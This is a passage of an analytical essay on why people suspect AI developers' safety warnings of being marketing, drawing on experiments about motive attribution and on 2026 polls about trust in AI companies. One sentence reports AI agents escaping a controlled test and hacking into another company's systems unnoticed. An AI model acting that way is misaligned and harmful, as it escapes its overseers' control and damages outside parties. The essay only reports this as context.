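The belief that others are selfish can also become true because people act on it. Ylikoski describes a person who is willing to cooperate but holds back because she expects nobody else to, which then confirms the same expectation in others. Similarly, an AI developer that believed its rivals' safety pledges were insincere would have less reason to keep its own. Its belief could be mistaken at first and later become accurate, and evidence of selfish conduct collected afterward would not show how that conduct began.

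### Cynical readings of what people do

Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich (1999) studied how people expect others to divide credit and blame. According to Ylikoski's summary, participants expected spouses and teammates to claim more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, but people overestimated their own part in both. A husband might claim too much of the credit for the cooking and too much of the blame for arguments. Ylikoski's explanation is that people see and remember more of what they do themselves.

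Kruger and Gilovich called the mistaken expectation naive cynicism. Their experiments concerned credit rather than money, but they show how an observer can mistake an ordinary error for a self-serving one. OpenAI's exaggerated fear of GPT-2 in 2019 could have been an ordinary error. The people who build a model spend more time than anyone else looking at its most impressive results, so they might overrate both its usefulness and its dangers.

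Clayton Critcher and David Dunning's *No good deed goes unquestioned* (2011) examined how people judge seemingly selfless acts. According to *The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), people judged these acts as more selfish than Bayesian reasoning (the revising of odds shown in the last section) would justify. The "cynical reconstruals" in Critcher and Dunning's subtitle are reinterpretations of good deeds as selfish, which let people keep their belief in the power of self-interest.

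An observer might think a company interested only in profit would be very unlikely to refuse a lucrative contract, then revise that estimate after the company refuses and call the refusal a publicity stunt. Experimenters can detect this change by asking for the estimate in advance, but readers of a news story about an AI company have almost never given one.

### Companies that gain from doing good

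George Newman and Daylian Cain (2014) reported that people can judge a charitable act that also benefits the person doing it more harshly than a purely selfish one, an effect they called tainted altruism. Alcala and colleagues repeated two of Newman and Cain's experiments with 501 people, a sample that resembled the US population in age, sex and ethnicity.

Participants read about Frank Mulberry, the fictional owner of a chain of department stores, who spent several million dollars to improve his company's reputation and attract customers. In one version he gave the money to a children's hospital, and in another he spent it on advertising. On a nine-point scale combining ethics, approval and liking, participants rated him lower when he donated the money (5.28) than when he advertised (6.76), an effect size of 0.84. They also considered him more deceptive when he donated.

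Reminding participants of the alternative reversed the result. Those who read that Mulberry could have bought advertising instead, leaving charity with nothing, rated the donor 6.56. Those who read that the advertiser could have helped his reputation equally well by donating rated him 5.58. Without the reminder, people seem to compare the donor with someone who gives and gains nothing. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos likewise looks self-interested if the comparison is a company that withheld a model and gained no publicity, but more creditable if it is a company that released a dangerous model to everyone.

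In the second experiment, participants imagined they ran either a charity or a corporation and had to choose a promoter to raise funds. One promoter raised more but kept more for himself. Participants in charge of a charity gave up more money to avoid him than those in charge of a corporation did, and they rated him less moral, though no less beneficial. The researchers excluded 149 people for failing a comprehension question or making inconsistent choices, but the difference in moral ratings remained when they included everyone.

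These results show that people dislike a mixture of charity and gain, but not that they see gain where there is none, since participants were told outright that Mulberry donated for the publicity.

People may also be objecting to a broken promise rather than to the profit. In an earlier experiment by Makov and Newman (2016), participants read about a phone company that collected old handsets and resold them at a profit. They rated the company lower when the scheme was presented as recycling than as a business opportunity. Alempaki, Isoni and Read noted in *Deception aversion, communal norm violation and consumer responses to prosocial initiatives* that in the recycling version, the company also broke a promise, because it told customers it would recycle their phones and then sold most of them.

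Alempaki and colleagues repeated the experiment and added a version that kept the environmental purpose but called the scheme reselling from the start. In their analysis of 285 people, the penalty disappeared in the new version. In a later study, deception lowered the company's ratings even when it earned no profit. They also tested twice for a penalty for profit without deception and found effect sizes of 0.01 and 0.28, compared with 0.46 in the original experiment.

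This evidence suggests that people mind a company profiting much less than they mind it misrepresenting what it is doing. A developer might lose little goodwill by saying openly that its safety work helps sales, but a lot if it denied any commercial interest and was later found to have one. How much such suspicion affects whether people believe a company's warnings is a separate question.

Ellen, Webb and Mohr (2006) found that consumers attributed companies' good works to a mix of motives, some self-interested and some not. That counts against the idea that people automatically explain what companies do by profit alone, though they could still give money too much weight among the motives.

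Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) came closer to testing beliefs about real companies. They studied the belief that profit implies harm to society, and compared people's views with outside measures. Such a comparison can show that people exaggerate the harm companies do, but not that they misjudge companies' motives, because a firm may do a great deal of good entirely for money. If a drug company cures a disease in order to sell the cure, someone who thinks the company is harmful and after profit is wrong only about the harm.

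### Can the findings be applied to firms?

Evidence that people overestimate self-interest in individuals, such as potential blood donors, doesn't show that they overestimate it in firms. Company directors have duties to shareholders, who can sell their shares or replace the board if profits disappoint them. *Cynicism, the Heuristic Pharmakon*, an essay critical of modern capitalism, goes further and calls cynicism about transnational corporations a safe bet on the ground that the profit motive governs them so exclusively, but it doesn't test this claim. A more modest version is difficult to reject. If we know only that a large company made a decision, we should expect money to have mattered more than it does when a student considers giving blood.

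A company can also override the motives of the people who work for it. Experimental History, which is generally sceptical of incentive-based explanations, gives the example of Wells Fargo. The bank pressed its employees to sell several financial products to each customer, and they met the targets by opening fake accounts. It fired those who refused or complained. A survey of the remaining staff might well have found, as Heath did at Citibank, that most ranked pay low among their motives, but customers would still have had fake accounts opened in their names.

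The Citibank results are also a problem for the objection. Those employees worked for a for-profit bank, yet they said they cared more about using their skills and doing something worthwhile than about pay. Directors' duty to shareholders doesn't establish what a particular researcher or executive wanted. The duty is also looser at public benefit corporations such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though the experiments don't show how often their directors use that freedom.

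The experiments by Heath and by Miller and Ratner are a good reason to ask for further evidence when a critic says that Anthropic's researchers talk about catastrophe because they want to get rich, since people tend to get this sort of judgement wrong. The experiments have little bearing on the claim that competition and investors push the company towards certain decisions whatever its staff want.

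Measuring the error for companies would require knowing how strongly money influenced their decisions. Miller and Ratner could ask about blood donation with and without a payment, but no one can observe Anthropic announcing Mythos both with and without a share sale approaching. Researchers could adapt Heath's method by asking a developer's staff to rank their own motives and asking outsiders to predict the ranking. They would learn something about the staff but little about the company, and employees who own shares would have reason to give flattering answers.

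None of the experiments described here asked participants about an AI company, so they do not show whether people overestimate financial motives at frontier developers, or by how much. Someone correcting for the bias would know which way to adjust a judgement about an individual researcher, but not how far. For the company as a whole, they would not know even the direction.

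## Experiments on how inferred motives change belief

Someone who concludes that Anthropic warned about Mythos to impress investors still has to decide whether Mythos is dangerous. Listeners tend to conflate the question of motive with the question of danger, and psychologists have studied this since at least the 1960s. How listeners do so depends a lot on what they expected the speaker to say.

### Speakers who argue against their own interest

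In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people arguments about the powers of the courts and attributed them either to a criminal or to a prosecutor. According to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, the criminal was very persuasive when he called for stronger law enforcement and much less so when he called for leniency. A criminal gains nothing from tougher courts, so his audience could not explain his opinion as self-interest.

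Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) investigated the reasoning behind such results. Their participants read about a small town whose main company could either overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the local river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he used to work with environmental interests, others that he used to work with industry. The experimenters also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

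Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes two suspicions that these details could raise:

- Knowledge bias means that the speaker believes what he says, but his background has given him a skewed view of the facts. Participants suspected this of the lawyer with environmental connections.
- Reporting bias means that the speaker adjusts what he says to his situation. Participants suspected this when the lawyer defended the river in front of people who wanted it defended.

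Participants considered the first kind of speaker sincere and the second insincere. They found both less persuasive than a speaker who said something they did not expect from him.

An AI company can face both suspicions. A researcher who joined a developer because she feared the technology might be sincere and still have a skewed view of it. An executive preparing a share sale might not mean what he says. Profit-motive explanations usually allege insincerity. Proof that the executive is sincere would answer that charge, but not satisfy a listener who thinks he has spent too long among people who agree with him.

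The participants' reasoning resembles the weighing of odds in the earlier contract example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the environmental lawyer would give his speech with probability 0.95 if the river were in danger and 0.9 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so his speech should barely change voters' beliefs. If the probabilities for the industry lawyer were 0.5 and 0.1, his speech would multiply the odds of danger by five.

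A river is no safer just because the man defending it would have defended it anyway. Similarly, a company's financial interest in a warning about its product is a reason to give the warning less weight, but it isn't evidence that the product is harmless.

It is less clear whether real listeners just give a suspect message no weight or go on to reject it. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations.

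Wood also reports that some experiments of this kind did not produce the predicted effect, and that few researchers had checked what their participants expected the speaker to say. She suspects that if a claim is very far from what listeners already think, they may not believe the speaker is making it because of the facts, even if he gains little from it. That could matter for a developer that talks about catastrophe to people who have never considered one likely.

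### A developer that calls its product dangerous

Everyone could see that a criminal would prefer lenient courts, but people disagree about whether an AI company benefits from alarm. The experiments on self-interest therefore suggest that a company's warnings could be either less or more persuasive, depending on whether people think alarm helps or hurts the company.

A reader who assumes that alarm is bad for business treats Anthropic's warning about Mythos like the criminal's call for tougher courts and becomes more worried. One who assumes that alarm sells learns nothing from the warning, because it resembles the environmental lawyer's speech to environmentalists. Both readers find a statement more convincing when the speaker's motives wouldn't predict it, yet their views differ more after the warning than before.

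Suspicion may also affect some parts of a warning more than others. A reader can accept Anthropic's claim about what Mythos can do but reject its stated reason for holding the model back. The marketing explanation depends on customers or investors accepting the claim about abilities, because a warning that everyone dismissed as advertising would not work well as advertising.

Companies can try to avoid this suspicion by citing speakers with nothing to sell, as Anthropic's spokesperson did by sending blog posts from other organisations to the BBC. Less honest firms imitate such speakers. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes advertisers paying writers to pose online as delighted customers, sometimes with deliberate typing errors, because readers trust a reviewer who has no stake in the sale. Outside confirmation of a safety claim is worth more if readers can check that its source is independent.

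A company may also have a selfish reason for candour other than looking powerful. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, used simulated jury trials to study a tactic in which a lawyer reveals damaging facts about the client before the other side can. In Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005), Williams says that a lawyer who brings up the worst evidence first reduces its effect. A developer that describes its model's failures in a system card may gain in the same way, because a journalist who finds them later has less of a story. The public still learns about the failures, though, just as the jury still hears the evidence.

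### Energy companies and carbon storage

The closest parallel from another industry concerns carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power stations and factories and buries it. As with advanced AI, few members of the public could evaluate the technology themselves, so their views depended heavily on whom they trusted.

Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009), in *Just say what they expect you to say*, gave 78 students at Leiden University a text about the technology. The students then read an argument in favour of it, which came either from environmental groups or from industrial organisations and gave either environmental or economic reasons. Asked beforehand what lay behind each group's opinion, students rated economic concerns at 6.13 out of 7 for industry and 2.90 for the environmental groups. They later rated how honest the group seemed, also out of 7:

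| | Gave environmental reasons | Gave economic reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environmental groups | 4.64 | 3.75 |
| Industrial organisations | 3.03 | 3.58 |

Each group seemed more honest when it gave the reasons students expected of it, but only the difference for the environmental groups was statistically significant. With about 20 students in each cell of the table, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference for industry, but it is not good evidence of one.

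Students' trust in a group was almost unrelated to how strongly they thought economic concerns motivated it (a correlation of 0.03), but strongly related to how honest they thought it was (0.76). The second correlation is probably due in part to the questionnaire, since asking whether a group is honest is close to asking whether it is trustworthy. The first is harder to dismiss, and it shows that these students did not trust a group less just because they thought it wanted money. This fits the later finding by Alempaki and colleagues that people object more to deception than to profit.

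The criminal in the research on self-interest gained by defying expectations, whereas the industrial organisations in Terwel and colleagues' study seemed to lose by it. The results may differ because the criminal took a position that could hurt him, while the organisations favoured a technology that suited them and gave a noble reason for doing so. Audiences seem to discount such a reason because a speaker risks nothing by giving it.

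AI developers take positions, such as telling customers that a model is dangerous, which may or may not hurt the company. They also give reasons for their conduct, such as saying that they withheld a model out of concern for the public. If the students' reactions carry over to AI companies, people would find Anthropic more honest if it added that a disaster caused by Mythos would also have been terrible for business.

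In a later journal article, published in 2009, Terwel and colleagues found that people responded badly when organisations gave only environmental reasons for carbon storage, and less badly when the organisations added a financial reason. Giving only financial reasons worked about as well as giving both. This account of the findings comes from *Communicated and attributed motives for sustainability initiatives in the energy industry*, by van Prooijen, Bartels and Meester.

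A suspicious reader could apply the same reasoning to the researchers. Terwel explains in the preface to his dissertation, *Origins and consequences of public trust* (2009), that he worked within a Dutch research programme whose participants included oil and gas companies, electricity companies and environmental groups, all of which favoured carbon storage. The programme aimed to avoid spending millions on a technology that the public would then reject. The funders' interest in winning trust explains why they paid for the research, but it isn't an obvious reason to expect this particular result.

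### Admitting a business motive

Being open about money does not always help a company. Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier (2003) compared companies that gave only public-spirited reasons for a good deed with companies that also admitted a benefit to themselves. According to a summary by van Prooijen and colleagues, the admission improved people's opinion of the company only if the experimenters had first asked them to think about why the company was doing it. People who had not considered the question preferred the company that mentioned only the public good, apparently because the admission raised a suspicion they hadn't had.

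Research on other energy projects fits this pattern. *Public trust in energy suppliers' communicated motives for investing in wind power* (2019), an earlier paper by van Prooijen, reports three experiments in which companies seemed more sincere and trustworthy when they expressed concern for the environment. Admitting a financial motive made no difference to trust. Most people already like wind power, so they may see little reason to question companies' motives for investing in it.

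Van Prooijen's later experiment with Bartels and Meester added legal requirements as a possible motive. The 117 participants, recruited in the Netherlands, read a web page from a fictional oil company that was cutting its greenhouse gas emissions. Every version of the page mentioned concern for the environment. In some versions the company also acknowledged that the cuts would save money, in some that tightening regulations were a reason for them, and in some both.

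Either admission made the company's concern seem less sincere. On a seven-point scale, average ratings of sincere concern fell from 4.01 to 3.51 when the company mentioned the law and from 3.89 to 3.53 when it mentioned money. Only the financial admission made the company look more selfish. Agreement that the company was exploiting environmental problems rose from 4.08 to 4.63 with that admission, and agreement that it was pursuing ordinary business goals rose from 5.31 to 5.56.

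The researchers' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that people don't tend to suspect oil companies of cutting emissions mainly for money or to obey the law. Participants who had read nothing about money already rated ordinary business goals as a motive at 5.31 out of 7, so most of them must have assumed that the company expected to benefit. The admission raised that rating by only a quarter of a point.

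Developers that test their models partly because a law requires it could probably say so without looking greedier, though they would get less credit for caring. It is harder to say whether they should volunteer that safety is good for sales, and the answer may depend on where people read it. Someone reading a company's web page may not be thinking about motives, but a news article that quotes critics has already prompted readers to do so, much as Forehand and Grier prompted some of their participants. An open admission in the article might help the company.

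These energy studies measured trust and opinions about motives, not whether people believed the technical claims, such as how much the oil company would cut its emissions or whether buried carbon dioxide would stay underground. Someone could think an oil company cares only about money and still accept its emissions figures, especially if an auditor had checked them.

### Whether warnings attract customers

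The marketing explanation assumes that a warning can make people want the product more. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels on violent television programmes increased viewers' interest in them. Psychologists usually explain this "forbidden fruit" effect by reactance, people's tendency to want something more when someone tries to restrict their freedom to have it.

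The result makes the marketing explanation more plausible, because it rules out the simple objection that no sensible company would call its own product harmful. It doesn't take the explanation very far, for several reasons:

- A viewer risks little by watching a violent film, whereas a business that buys an AI model may have to answer for what it does. Its lawyers may read a warning quite differently from a curious student.
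- Interest is not a purchase. Developers earn much of their money from customers who use a model every day, and curiosity may wear off long before the contract comes up for renewal.
- A warning label seems to come from someone who wants people to stay away. Readers know that a developer wants to sell, so its warning may not feel like a restriction at all, unless the company really does keep the model from them.

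The content of the warning probably matters as well. Fans of violent films learn from a violence label that they will get what they want. Similarly, a warning that a model is extremely good at finding security flaws describes something a security team would pay for, while a warning that it deceives users or ignores their instructions describes a defect. If developers issued warnings only as advertising, they should say a lot about dangerous abilities and very little about unreliable behaviour. Readers can check this prediction against the system cards.

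### Two experiments about AI

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, studied false claims about the use of AI. Their 401 American participants imagined buying health insurance from a fictional company that said either that it used AI or that it did not. Later they fell ill, and the insurer paid less than they had hoped. They then learned whether it had really used AI to calculate the payment, and rated the company from 1 to 7:

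| | Company said it used AI | Company said it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It did use AI | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| It did not use AI | 2.44 | 3.39 |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla conclude that falsely denying the use of AI hurts a company (3.39 against 2.12), but falsely boasting about using it does not (2.49 against 2.44). People who discovered a false denial also felt more betrayed.

Reading across the rows, however, suggests that the false boast did more damage than the false denial. Among companies that used AI, those that denied it scored 0.37 points lower than those that told the truth. Among companies that did not use AI, those that claimed to use it scored 0.95 points lower than those that told the truth. The most likely reason is that participants disliked AI being involved in their insurance claims, so a company lost favour both by using it and by saying that it did. The experiment therefore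 only weakly supports the idea that people forgive exaggeration about AI. It also didn't involve any claim about danger, and participants learned the truth, which readers of a safety claim often cannot do.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, come closer to measuring how suspicion affects belief, although the speaker in their experiments is a chatbot. They asked 3,208 Americans for their views on political questions, such as whether to build denser housing, then had them talk to a chatbot instructed to change those views. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice warning that chatbots may slant what they present and "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information".

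People who had not seen the notice moved about 8 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot argued for. The notice, which suggested an ulterior motive in general terms, cut this movement by 48 per cent. In the second of the two experiments, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. The notice did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI overall.

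The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and the notice both raised a suspicion about motives and mentioned that chatbots make honest mistakes. If company warnings work similarly, one sentence in a news story about a coming share sale could remove much of a warning's effect, even if the journalist never showed that the warning was false. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the notice made people more accurate. They chose questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say researchers still need to find out how to make people more discerning rather than just harder to persuade. That question is the more important one for AI risk, because a public that discounted every company warning by half would also discount the accurate ones.

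### The same warning from different speakers

None of these experiments varied whether the same claim about AI risk came from a developer, an academic or a former employee, so they do not measure how much less people believe a warning because it comes from a developer. They also do not show whether suspicion weakens belief in a model's abilities as much as belief in its dangers, or whether AI warnings attract paying customers.

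A good test would need to do more than attribute the same text to three different people, because they would differ in more than their financial interest. An academic has no shares in the company but knows less about its unreleased models. A former employee knows the models and no longer draws a salary there, but may still own shares or may have left because of a quarrel. In Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's terms, leaving the company removes some reasons to suspect reporting bias and may add reasons to suspect knowledge bias.

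The experimenter would therefore have to ask participants in advance whether they think such a warning helps the company's sales, and include a version of the warning that names no source. Afterwards, the experimenter could ask separate questions about the model's abilities, its dangers and the speaker's honesty. If the developer was less persuasive than the academic only among participants who thought warnings help sales, suspicion of a profit motive would be the likely cause. If the developer was less persuasive among all participants, people might trust academics more on scientific questions regardless of who stands to make money.

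## Surveys of trust in AI companies

In late September 2026, about three-quarters of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Almost as many were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a danger some of those leaders had warned about. Pollsters usually ask whether people trust AI companies, but seldom why they think the companies act as they do.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

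Both figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, and the margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | |
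| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lot | 3% | Very concerned | 38% |
| Some | 21% | Somewhat concerned | 35% |
| Not so much | 29% | Not so concerned | 14% |
| None at all | 45% | Not concerned at all | 11% |

People with no trust at all outnumbered those with a lot of trust by 15 to 1. Opinion about the danger was less one-sided, and some of the concern may be mild. Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could "potentially" threaten human survival, so someone who put the chance at 1 per cent might reasonably answer "somewhat concerned".

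In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, and 47 per cent said they should slow down.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September produced a similar number from a different question. Of 1,277 adults surveyed online, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, with a margin of error of 3 points, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. This is weaker evidence of distrust than it looks, because someone who believed what AI executives were saying could also have this worry. Several executives had just called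 for slower development and more oversight, and 69 per cent of respondents had followed that news.

Two other autumn surveys asked more about AI than about the companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they preferred slowing development to stopping it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), published in October, reports a survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In that survey, 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

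Many Americans already viewed AI negatively before the executives spoke up in September. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, which could be sampling error. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI, particularly those of young adults, had become less favourable after improving for two years. In an Economist/YouGov poll from earlier in the year, cited in Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*, 70 per cent said that AI was "moving too fast".

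The warnings may still have had an effect. These questions are about AI in general, and fear of extinction or distrust of executives could have grown while overall attitudes toward AI stayed the same.

### How far distrust and concern overlap

Quinnipiac's totals show that many people hold both views. If 74 per cent of a sample distrust the leaders, only 26 per cent are left who do not. Even if all of that 26 per cent were concerned about human survival, the rest of the concerned group would have to come from the people who distrust the leaders:

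73 − (100 − 74) = 47 per cent

The two totals, 74 and 73 per cent, mean that at least 47 per cent of the sample were both distrustful and concerned. The overlap could be as high as 73 per cent, and it would be about 54 per cent if the two attitudes were unrelated (0.74 × 0.73). If sampling error had made both totals 3.5 points too high, the minimum would fall to 40 per cent.

The same calculation gives a much weaker result for people with strong views. Those "very concerned" about AI (38 per cent) and those with no trust "at all" in the people building it (45 per cent) add up to less than 100 per cent, so the totals do not prove that the two groups overlap, though some overlap is likely.

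Nor do the totals show whether distrust makes people less concerned. Each row of this table fits Quinnipiac's published figures:

| | Concerned, among those who trust the leaders | Concerned, among those who distrust them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distrust goes with much less concern | 100% | about 65% |
| Distrust makes no difference | 73% | 73% |
| Distrust goes with much more concern | 0% | over 95% |

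The truth is presumably between the extreme cases in the top and bottom rows. If it is nearer the top, people may be discounting the companies' warnings, as listeners did with suspect speakers in the experiments on source and belief, though most distrustful people would still be concerned. A pollster could narrow the range by publishing the level of concern separately for people who trust the leaders and people who do not.

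Even that comparison would not show the direction of causation. Someone might reject a warning because she distrusts the company, but she might also distrust the company because she thinks it is frightening people without good reason.

### Whether people think the warnings are sincere

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a poll for Politico, the political news organisation, only 26 per cent of respondents thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The subject was fresh, as an Anthropic researcher had resigned in alarm a few days earlier and Dario Amodei had just called for a slowdown.

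Landymore does not give the wording of the question or the other answers. If respondents could only agree or disagree, up to 74 per cent rejected the marketing explanation. If they chose from several explanations, some of the 74 per cent may have picked another selfish one, such as a wish to shape regulation, and others may have had no opinion. Landymore concludes that the public is largely "buying" what AI executives are saying. That goes too far, because people can believe in a danger without having got the idea from them.

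Even so, 26 per cent is far below the 74 per cent who told Quinnipiac they distrusted the leaders. The polls had different samples, but they were less than two weeks apart and both aimed to represent American adults. If both figures are right for that population, at least 48 per cent of it (74 minus 26) distrusts AI leaders but does not regard their warnings as a marketing stunt. Distrust of the companies is therefore a poor guide to how many people accept the marketing explanation.

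The people who think the warnings are a stunt may mostly be people who see little danger from AI. In the same Politico poll, 22 per cent said that the risk of AI destroying humanity was very small or non-existent, close to the number who called the warnings a stunt. Whether these were the same people is unknown. If they were, their doubts about the motive could follow from their doubts about the danger, since someone who thinks a warning is false will look for another reason for it.

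### Why people may share a concern with companies they distrust

People hear about the dangers of AI from many speakers besides chief executives. According to The Straits Times, Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, have both called for federal action. Neither man sells AI models. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, referred to the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everyone, but he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

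The strength of some people's fears also suggests that they did not simply adopt the companies' view. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent of Americans thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a much stronger claim than Hubinger's, which they may not have heard.

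Events may have made people more afraid of AI and less trusting of the companies at the same time. Over the summer OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first. People who read about this had reason to think AI could be hard to control and to doubt OpenAI's precautions, without any executive persuading them. Futurism lists more ordinary harms that could have had the same effect, including air pollution from xAI's data centre in Memphis, scams, and mental breakdowns among heavy chatbot users.

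A warning can also reduce trust in the person who gives it. If the manager of a chemical plant tells the neighbours that the plant might explode, they have good reason to believe him, because he knows the plant and the admission is embarrassing. They also have good reason to ask why he is still running it. Similarly, an AI executive who says the technology could kill everyone, but keeps building it, may convince people of the danger and lose their trust. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September made this criticism when he accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

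People who see the executives' warning as a confession believe it, while those who see it as an advertisement usually do not. The published polls cannot show how many distrustful people hold each view. Comparing trust among people who had and had not followed the executives' statements would help a little, though people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways. A pollster could do better by reading one of the statements to a random half of the sample before asking about trust. If people hear the warning as a confession, that half should worry more about AI and trust AI companies less.

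Distrust may also be one of the causes of concern. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans came out ahead, by 52 per cent to 33. For anyone who fears what people will do with AI, the character of those in charge of it is part of the danger. (Respondents may have been thinking of criminals or foreign governments, of course, and not of company executives.)

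Some of the distrust may not be specific to AI companies. In a May CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans said government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, and the October AP-NORC poll found that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A public this dissatisfied might rate almost any powerful group poorly. Asking the same trust question about the heads of banks, drug companies and oil companies would help show how unusual the distrust of AI executives is.

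### Opinion in other countries

A Politico poll asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain) about the risks of AI. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that between 55 and 65 per cent in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or absent. An average of 12 per cent across the six countries chose the most pessimistic answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The American figure was 17 per cent, so the other five countries must have averaged about 11.

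About half of the respondents wanted a pause in development. Support ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. In the United States, support was 48 per cent, and voters were more divided by party than in Britain.

People outside the United States share the concern, but these results cover only the technology, so they cannot show whether those people also distrust its makers. Most frontier developers are American, and Europeans might distrust them for being foreign as well as for being companies. At least one European leader, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, took the developers at their word, saying that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europe should be too.

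### Distrust of motives and distrust of competence

People can distrust a company's motives or its competence. Suppose one respondent thinks OpenAI would cut its testing short to beat a rival to market, and another thinks it tests as carefully as it knows how but cannot control its agents. Both might tell Quinnipiac that they have no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only the first is offering a product-first explanation. Other respondents may think well of the executives personally but object to a few unelected people making such large decisions.

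Poll questions rarely separate these views. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), a question from November, leaves respondents to decide what they might trust the leaders to do. The Reuters/Ipsos question about preventing harm is more specific, but a company may fail to do enough because it is greedy, because it is incompetent or because the problem is hard. Support for independent safety standards does not separate the views either, since outside inspection is useful against both dishonesty and honest mistakes.

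In the carbon storage experiment, trust in a company was almost unrelated to the belief that it cared only about money, so a low trust rating does not by itself show that people hold that belief. The relationship may be different for Americans judging AI executives, but researchers would have to ask them about both to find out.

CBS News (2026) came closer than most by asking about purposes. In a survey of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, it asked: "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" Respondents answered yes or no to each of four endings:

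| Ending | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give themselves more power | 78% | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 83% | 79% | 71% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 65% | 62% | 76% |

Most people attributed both selfish and public-spirited aims to the companies. On average, respondents said yes to almost three of the four endings. At least 49 per cent must have thought the companies wanted both power for themselves and scientific progress (78 + 71 − 100). Americans seem to see mixed motives in AI companies, much as the consumers studied by Ellen, Webb and Mohr did in other firms.

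In its write-up, CBS News (2026) describes power and replacing workers as the "top motives" that people saw. This slightly overstates the result, because respondents didn't have to say which aim mattered most. Someone who thought the companies cared mainly about curing diseases and a little about power would have answered yes to both, and so would someone who thought the reverse. A yes-or-no format also makes it easy to agree with everything, which may have inflated all four numbers.

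The differences between groups are still informative because everyone answered in the same format. Republicans were more likely to say the companies wanted scientific progress than to say they wanted power, and the reverse was true of Democrats. White respondents with a four-year degree said yes more often than those without one to all four endings, both flattering and unflattering. They were apparently readier to believe that companies have several aims at once, rather than more cynical overall.

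Profit was not among the endings, although power and replacing workers are both related to profit. The question was also about why companies promote AI use, and people may answer differently when a company warns against its own product or refuses to release it. For example, a respondent who thinks Anthropic sells Claude to make money, as it obviously does in part, may give a different reason for its decision to withhold Mythos.

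Open-ended questions can bring out reasons that a fixed list leaves out. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans what they wanted AI companies to know, and sorted the replies into 13 themes. Corporate responsibility and trust formed one theme and long-term existential risk another, which suggests that people can raise the two worries separately. But the participants had all volunteered to chat with an AI, so they were not a representative sample of Americans and probably included few of the people who distrust the technology most.

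## How commentators have explained developers' warnings

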